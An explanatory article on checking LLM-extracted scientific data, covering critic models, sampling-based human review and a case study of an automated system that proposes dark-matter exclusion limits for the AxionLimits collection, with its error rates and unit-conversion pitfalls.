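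The second was resampling, in which the critic checked a response one segment at a time and the model rewrote any segment that the critic rejected, with up to eight attempts. Stopping an error early matters because models tend to repeat their own mistakes, as Qwen3-8B did when it recounted its incomplete list of cycling results. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The largest was for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, where accuracy rose from 54.8% to 66.7%.

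But the researchers gave this critic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correct answer to every question, which no critic would have in real data extraction. In the medal-table example, it noticed the Soviet Union's misquoted silver medal count only when it knew that the answer was Sweden.

Yang and colleagues also trained a critic with 4 billion parameters that works without the answers. They trained it first to imitate Claude's judgments and then with reinforcement learning. On the same model and questions, resampling with this critic raised accuracy by 6.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the critic that had the answers. Both the missing answers and the new critic's much smaller size contribute to the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

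Training raised the small critic's F1 for detecting errors from 69.5% to 78.2% on a test in which half the segments contained errors. If its precision and recall were both 78%, it also flagged 22% of the correct segments. At those rates, in a dataset of 1,000 segments where only 5% contained errors, the critic would catch 39 of the 50 bad segments but also flag about 209 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. That is tolerable if each flag triggers another automatic reading, but it would soon tire a human reviewer.

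Some projects also use a model for the final check. Zelko, Bovy and Koblischke (2026), in *DarkMatterFM-Registry*, used a model to judge a sample of the records their pipeline had extracted. It rated 81% of the sections correct, 18% partly correct and none hallucinated. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself. The finding of no hallucinations would be more convincing if people had checked at least some of the same records.

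### Which values should a person check?

In *Human Verification of LLM-Powered Structured Data Extraction from Image Files*, Thornton, Seals-Nutt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to copy a scan of a 1957 table of foods eaten in Cameroon, then compared all 935 values with the scan. Thirteen (1.4%) were wrong. Some seemed to be copies of a nearby value, such as an ash content of 0.6 repeated in another column, and others replaced numbers that the scan had cut off.

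All 13 errors came after row 42 of the 85 rows, so someone who checked only the first 42 might have concluded that the table had no errors. A random sample of 100 values would have had about a 77% chance of including at least one error. Thornton and colleagues also doubt that using a model saves any time if every value is then checked, since typing the table by hand might have been faster.

In a large database, people can practically check only a sample of the values. If a person checks *n* randomly chosen values and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so 300 values without an error support a claim that the rate is below 1%. In *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, two people reviewed 200 abstracts spread over several categories, and the confidence intervals extended 10 to 12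 percentage points in each direction. With intervals that wide, a reviewer can tell a good system from a poor one but cannot distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 5%.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that errors are independent, but unit errors aren't. If a missed "nm" makes every value from a paper wrong, checking 30 values from each of ten papers is little better than checking one value from each. Finding no unit errors in ten papers is compatible with as many as 26% of all papers having them. It's better to check one value from each of 300 papers and, whenever one is wrong, to check the rest of that column.

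A person should examine every value that the automatic checks flag and a random sample of the values that pass. In the example with 10,000 values, a sample of 300 values on which the two models agree would contain about eight errors if the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes, and probably none if the models' errors are independent. The researcher can tell from this sample, but not from the rate of agreement, which column of the table applies.

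### What the reviewer sees

To check whether an extracted value is correct, a reviewer needs an image of the table cell with its row label, column heading, caption and footnotes, along with the number and unit as printed and the converted value. A reviewer who sees only "alloy A, lattice constant, 3.24 Å" can judge only whether the number is plausible, which a range check has already done. For a plot, the image should show the extracted point drawn on the original figure, with the axis labels visible. The reviewer also needs the definition of the quantity, to notice when a Burgers vector or a standard error is in the wrong field.

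If the model cited a cell in alloy B's row by mistake and the software crops the image to that cell, the reviewer will see a perfect match for 3.24 and miss the error. The image has to include the row label, and the reviewer has to read it.

Human checking doesn't remove every error. Vivekanantha and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people verified data that Claude models had extracted. The approach saved a median of 41 minutes per paper, but accuracy was 91%, so about one answer in eleven was still wrong after a person had checked it.

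One likely reason is that reviewers tend to accept numbers that look plausible. Gong and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on automated tools can weaken researchers' own analysis, though they don't measure how often reviewers approve wrong values. The critic that accepted seven silver medals for the Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake when it followed the reasoning in the response even though it had the table.

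If reviewers enter their own reading before they see the model's value, that value can't influence the reading. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it makes most sense for numbers that determine a result, such as the means and standard deviations in a meta-analysis. Having a person extract the values first and the model check them has the same benefit. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, with errors in 5.2% of the model's data, and proposes using the model as the second reader. In *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a 2026 meta-analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 checked extraction decisions against the source documents, and the human author made the final decisions.

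A project can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the values they check. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors and finds 40 real ones, the data probably contained about 50 real errors, of which about ten remain. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a value from a neighbouring entry or an unconverted unit, because a reviewer who catches every lattice constant of 900 Å may still approve an incorrect 3.24 Å. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues trained one version of their critic on artificial errors, such as swapped rows and deleted entries, it did well on familiar data but got worse at finding the real errors in financial tables and in another model's responses.

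## A full extraction system tested on 329 dark-matter papers

Most of the studies above tested one or two safeguards at a time. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* describes a system that combines structured records, range checks, comparisons within a paper, conversion by code and human review. Lanqing Yuan and Karthik Ramanathan, physicists at Washington University in St. Louis, built it to help maintain AxionLimits, a public collection of more than 600 results from dark-matter searches. One volunteer does most of the maintenance, which includes finding new papers, tracing their plots, converting the values and redrawing the collection's figures.

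### What an exclusion limit is

Dark matter is unseen matter whose gravity affects how galaxies move. It may consist of axions or dark photons, hypothetical particles that would interact very weakly with ordinary matter. Physicists call the strength of that interaction the coupling, often written *g*.

When an experiment finds no such particle, physicists can exclude, at each mass, any coupling large enough that the experiment would have detected the particle. The smallest excluded coupling is the exclusion limit. Papers usually plot this limit as a curve on two logarithmic axes, with mass along the bottom and coupling up the side. The excluded region lies above the curve.

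The quantity on the vertical axis depends on how the experiment works. In *Short-range, spin-dependent interactions of electrons* (2015), Terrano, Adelberger and colleagues hung a magnetized ring above a second, rotating ring and looked for a tiny twist caused by an unknown force. A particle carrying that force would have to interact with an electron in each ring, so the force would be proportional to *g* × *g*, and the paper plots *g*².

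Axion theorists often use *f*, the energy scale that sets how strongly axions interact. According to *Axions and Other Similar Particles* (O'Hare, Rybka and colleagues, 2025), the couplings are proportional to 1/*f*, so some papers plot 1/*f* and others plot *f* itself, which turns the curve upside down.

A telescope can look for light from decaying dark matter, and the natural result is then a lifetime. Wang, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectroscopic Search for Optical Emission Lines from Dark Matter Decay*, combined many spectra of dark sky near galaxies and found no unexplained line. They concluded that dark-matter particles with masses of 5 to 12 electronvolts (eV) that decay into two photons must have a lifetime of more than 3 × 10²⁵ seconds. For an axion of mass *m*, the review by O'Hare and colleagues gives the decay rate as *g*²*m*³/64π. The lifetime τ is 1 divided by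 that rate, so

*g* = √(64π / (τ*m*³))

With the units converted, the lifetime limit becomes a coupling of about 5.9 × 10⁻¹² per GeV (a billion electronvolts) at 5 eV and 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per GeV at 12 eV. The conversion turns a lower limit on the lifetime into an upper limit on the coupling, and a flat line into a sloping one, which multiplying by a constant could not do.

### Five ways to read the same limit

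Each day, the system searches new preprints for keywords, and a language model reads the titles and abstracts to find papers with new limits. It then tries to read each limit through up to five channels, which Yuan and Ramanathan rank by how little they depend on the model's interpretation. The table shows how often each channel supplied the chosen reading in the main test and how far those readings were from the AxionLimits curves:

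| Channel | Rank | Papers | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical files supplied with the paper | 5 | 3 | 0.00 dex |
| Tables | 4 | 3 | 0.16 dex |
| Coordinates in vector figures | 3.5 | 10 | 0.18 dex |
| Limits stated in the text | 3 | 133 | 0.20 dex |
| Images of figures | 2 | 118 | 0.15 dex |

An error of 0.17 dex is a factor of about 1.5. Readings from images were slightly more accurate than those from text despite their lower rank, although the two channels handled different papers. The 0.18 dex error for vector figures is more surprising, because code reads the coordinates almost exactly and the model only has to pick the right line. Most of that error must come from choosing the wrong curve, from conventions or from errors in the reference curves, but ten papers are too few to tell which.

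For one dark-photon search, by a team that included Yuan, the system compared a value from the figure with one from the text. The figure was a vector graphic, from which code recovered a curve of 124 points. At a mass of 0.05 eV, the curve gave a coupling of 1.34 × 10⁻¹², and the text gave 1.5 × 10⁻¹². The two values agreed to within 0.05 dex, and the system skipped the more expensive reading of the image.

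The team's own data file differed from the traced curve by a median of 0.03 dex. The system had read the plotted curve correctly, and most of the difference came from a statistical rule that raises the official limit above the plotted one in about a quarter of the mass range. The team withdrew the preprint two days later, and the system's weekly check of tracked papers then proposed removing the limit.

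### How code chooses a reading

The system runs several checks before choosing among the channels. Code rejects a curve if the model's notes show that it is a forecast of what an experiment could detect, because the collection lists forecasts separately. It lowers the priority of a curve outside the mass range given in the abstract. It also compares each curve from a figure with any numerical limit in the text, and rejects the curve if the two differ by more than a factor of 100 at the same mass.

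Code then compares the remaining candidates by eight rules, in this order:

1. The typical mass and coupling are physically plausible.
2. A traced curve isn't flat and covers at least a factor of ten in mass.
3. If the coupling is implausible, a standard power of ten would correct it.
4. The system has an approved conversion for the quantity.
5. The channel has a higher rank.
6. Another channel agrees within a factor of three.
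7. The model reports higher confidence.
8. The reading has more points.

The system applies the rules in order, and the first rule on which two candidates differ decides between them. It therefore chooses a single number from the text over a curve with 124 points and high confidence if the curve's values are physically implausible. Without this order, it could choose a long but wrong curve because the curve looks more complete.

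The second rule would reject even a perfect tracing of the limit that Wang and colleagues found, because that limit covers much less than a factor of ten in mass. The rule exempts limits taken from text and tables, so a single number from the abstract could outrank the full curve.

In the main test, the comparison with the text rejected 26 curves. Yuan and Ramanathan report that the automatic checks together stopped incorrect readings in 49 of the 329 papers. Checks on units and conventions sent 20 papers to a person.

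The factor-of-100 tolerance is loose enough to pass a curve that is ten times too high, so this comparison would miss a confusion of nanometres and ångströms. The range check catches larger slips, such as a mass in millionths of an electronvolt recorded in electronvolts, but it misses errors that leave a value within the plausible range.

### The square root taken twice or not at all

The largest errors came from conversions. In an early version of the system, both the model and the code could convert values. The paper by Terrano and colleagues shows what went wrong. For particles lighter than 30 millionths of an electronvolt, it limits *g*² to about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, while AxionLimits stores *g*. The correct conversion is one square root:

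| What happens | Recorded value of *g* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Either the model or the code takes the root | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | None |
| Each leaves the root to the other | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.1 dex too low |
| Both take the root | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 dex too high |

Yuan and Ramanathan describe both mistakes as errors of about 8 dex, but the arithmetic gives that figure only for the missing root and about 4 dex for the extra root. With the root missing, the experiment appears more than 100 million times as sensitive as it was, and the collection would exclude particles that nobody has tested for. An extra root makes a strong result look more than 10,000 times weaker.

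The model could read every point in the figure correctly and still cause either error. The text might not reveal the error either, because this paper also states its limit as a square there, and the readings of both the figure and the text can omit the square root.

The system now does all conversions in code. The model returns the values exactly as plotted and names the quantity, for example "*g*²". The code looks up that quantity in a registry of approved conversions and applies the conversion once. After this change, the error for the same paper was 0.04 dex, or about 10%.

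The registry also includes conversions other than square roots. Some papers report an axion's coupling to neutrons or protons per GeV, which the code has to multiply by twice the mass of the neutron or proton. Limits on oscillating electric dipole moments need a different factor at each axion mass. Yuan and Ramanathan derived the factors with an AI physics assistant, then checked them against the collection's plotting code and the physics literature. If the model's label for a quantity isn't in the registry, the paper goes to a person. The code now checks the full description of the quantity, not just a familiar symbol.

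The main test can't confirm all of these factors, so the separate checks against the literature matter. Code converts both the extracted curve and the reference curve before comparing them. If the registry multiplied both by the particle's mass instead of twice the mass, both curves would be half their correct height and the measured error would still be zero.

### Catching a false description

The model can still break the rule by taking the square root itself and labelling the result "*g*²". The code would then take a second root. To prevent this, each conversion checks whether the values are plausible for the quantity the model named.

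Suppose the model returns 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ and labels it *g*². If that value is typical of *g* and much too large for *g*², the code treats the label as wrong and leaves the number unchanged. In one case, taking another square root would have added an error of 6 dex. Three papers triggered this check, and their final errors were 0.13, 0.2 and 3.4 dex. The paper with the 3.4 dex error still had a reading error unrelated to the conversion.

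The check works only if the plausible ranges for *g* and *g*² are clearly separated. The gap between them can be smaller than the 8 dex error suggests. Terrano and colleagues mention another type of measurement that limits the squared electron coupling to about 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than 2 dex below their own limit on the unsquared coupling. If weaker experiments report even larger limits on the squared coupling, the two ranges can overlap, and you can't tell from size alone which quantity a number represents.

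### Accuracy on the 329 papers

The main test used papers whose measured limits were already in AxionLimits. Code could not compare the numbers for 58 of them. Some of these comparisons failed because of system errors, such as choosing the wrong type of coupling or returning no points, and others because the reference curves were missing or unusable. In another four papers, the extracted and reference curves had no masses in common, which left 267 papers to compare.

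Yuan and Ramanathan ran the same system with three Anthropic models:

| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 267 | 265 | 229 |
| Median error | 0.17 dex | 0.18 dex | 0.62 dex |
| Errors above 1 dex | 36 | 34 | 90 |
| Errors above 3 dex | 12 | 11 | 40 |

The median excludes papers for which there was nothing to compare. Across all 329 papers, Fable 5's results were within a factor of two of the reference for 167 (51%) and within a factor of ten for 231 (70%). A curator who accepted every result without checking it would add many poor limits to the collection.

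Replacing Opus 4.8 with the newer Fable 5 made almost no difference, with a median difference of 0.000 dex on the 255 papers where both could be scored. Improving the system without changing the model helped much more, reducing the average error across coupling types from 1.46 to 0.43 dex. However, Yuan and Ramanathan developed the rules on the same papers they used for the test, so part of that gain may not carry over to new papers.

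The reference curves are uncertain too, because the AxionLimits curator traced many of them from the same figures. The researchers checked ten references taken from tables and text and found a gap of about 0.03 dex. They did not measure the gap for curves traced from figures, where it is probably larger, and they advise caution in interpreting differences below 0.1 dex. The scoring is also somewhat generous, because if AxionLimits has several curves from a paper, the system's result is compared with whichever one it matches best.

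The remaining large errors mostly come from choosing the wrong curve or mass range. The median error was 1.04 dex for papers that limit *f* directly. Some of their figures show separate patches for individual stars or other objects, with no single line to trace. The model sometimes calculated a curve from the paper's formulas instead, which produced inferred values and bypassed the rule that code should do the conversions.

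### An agent that does its own conversions

Yuan and Ramanathan also tested a different approach, in which an AI agent handles the whole paper. The agent can open the paper's PDF and source files, write and run Python code, and decide how to read the limit. It also converts the values into the form AxionLimits uses. Its instructions forbid it to consult AxionLimits or any other collection of limits.

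With Fable 5, the agent achieved joint success on 52.6% of papers, compared with 20.9% for the fixed pipeline. Joint success requires a result to meet several conditions at once, and is evidently much harder to achieve than being near the reference curve. The fixed pipeline succeeded on about 51% of the 329 papers under a looser standard, which required an error below 0.32 dex and coverage of at least half the reference curve's mass range.

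The better workflow broke the rule that code should do all the conversions, which counts against the rule, but the two workflows also differed in almost every other way. The pipeline reads a paper once through fixed channels, while the agent can enlarge a figure, try another method or test its answer before finishing. Any of these differences could explain the gain. Missing conversions in the registry probably explain little of it, since they prevented scoring for only 16 of the 329 papers in the main test, or about 5%, and the gap between the workflows is 32 percentage points.

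The agent also had help with the physics. Its instructions define every standard quantity and warn about common mistakes. For instance, they explain that a neutron coupling of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV becomes 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ when multiplied by twice the neutron's mass. The instructions therefore contain much of the registry in prose form. An agent with Python can also use code to do the arithmetic once it has chosen the formula.

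The double conversion happened because two parts of the system could both convert values, and neither had a way to check whether the other had already done so. An agent that does every conversion itself avoids this problem, although it can still use the wrong formula. The evidence therefore supports a rule that exactly one step should convert each value and the record should show which step it was, but not a ban on conversion by models.

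The record should also keep the plotted value, even when an agent does the conversion. If the record contains "*g*² = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, as plotted" beside *g* = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, it is obvious that the agent didn't take the square root. A better test of the original rule would be to run the same agent twice, once converting the values itself and once passing the plotted values to the registry.

### Repeated readings and stated confidence

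Yuan and Ramanathan combined three readings of each paper in a set of 30, many with difficult figures, where they expected repetition to help most. This improved the result by only 0.003 dex and tripled the cost. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because the median for a set of papers can change by about 0.04 dex between runs.

Most of the variation between runs arose when the system switched between taking values from the text and tracing them from a figure. In three runs on the same 100 papers, it switched at least once for 28% of them. The extracted values changed by less than 0.03 dex between two runs for about half the papers, but by as much as 7 dex for a few. Averaging several tracings makes the curve smoother, but it doesn't help if the system then chooses a bad number from the text instead.

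The model's stated confidence was more useful. The researchers sorted 271 papers into five groups by confidence and applied the looser standard of success described above:

| Average confidence | Papers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 43 | 41.9% |
| 0.58 | 58 | 37.9% |
| 0.68 | 49 | 57.1% |
| 0.77 | 52 | 76.9% |
| 0.86 | 69 | 85.5% |

A reviewer could reasonably start with the papers that have low confidence scores, but accepting the highest-scoring group without review would still let through about ten failures among 69 papers. The model used only 13 different scores, and a fifth of the papers received the same one, so small differences in confidence mean little. The system uses the score to break ties and to label proposals for review, but never to accept or reject a result.

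### Proposals waiting for review

The system has run on new papers since summer 2026. It writes the code needed to add each limit to AxionLimits and submits the change for review on the researchers' own copy of the collection. As of the latest version of the paper, nobody had merged any of these proposals into AxionLimits. The researchers chose this because the field has no agreed process for approving data produced by AI. As a result, there is no evidence yet of how much time the system saves a curator or how many errors a curator would miss.

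Each proposal includes a plot with the new limit in red and all existing limits in grey. A specialist would immediately notice a curve eight powers of ten too low, but smaller errors are harder to see. The vertical axis of a similar plot in the review by O'Hare and colleagues covers 13 powers of ten, so an error of a factor of two moves a curve by only 2% of the axis, and the reviewer has to open the paper to catch it.

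Reading a paper with Fable 5 costs an estimated $0.88. Haiku 4.5 costs about a tenth as much, but with one to three new papers a day, using it saves at most a few dollars a day, and its 40 very large errors would take far more of a curator's time. Yuan and Ramanathan expect better reading methods to help more than larger models. They would prefer that physicists publish their limits as data files, as collider experiments already do through the public archive HEPData.
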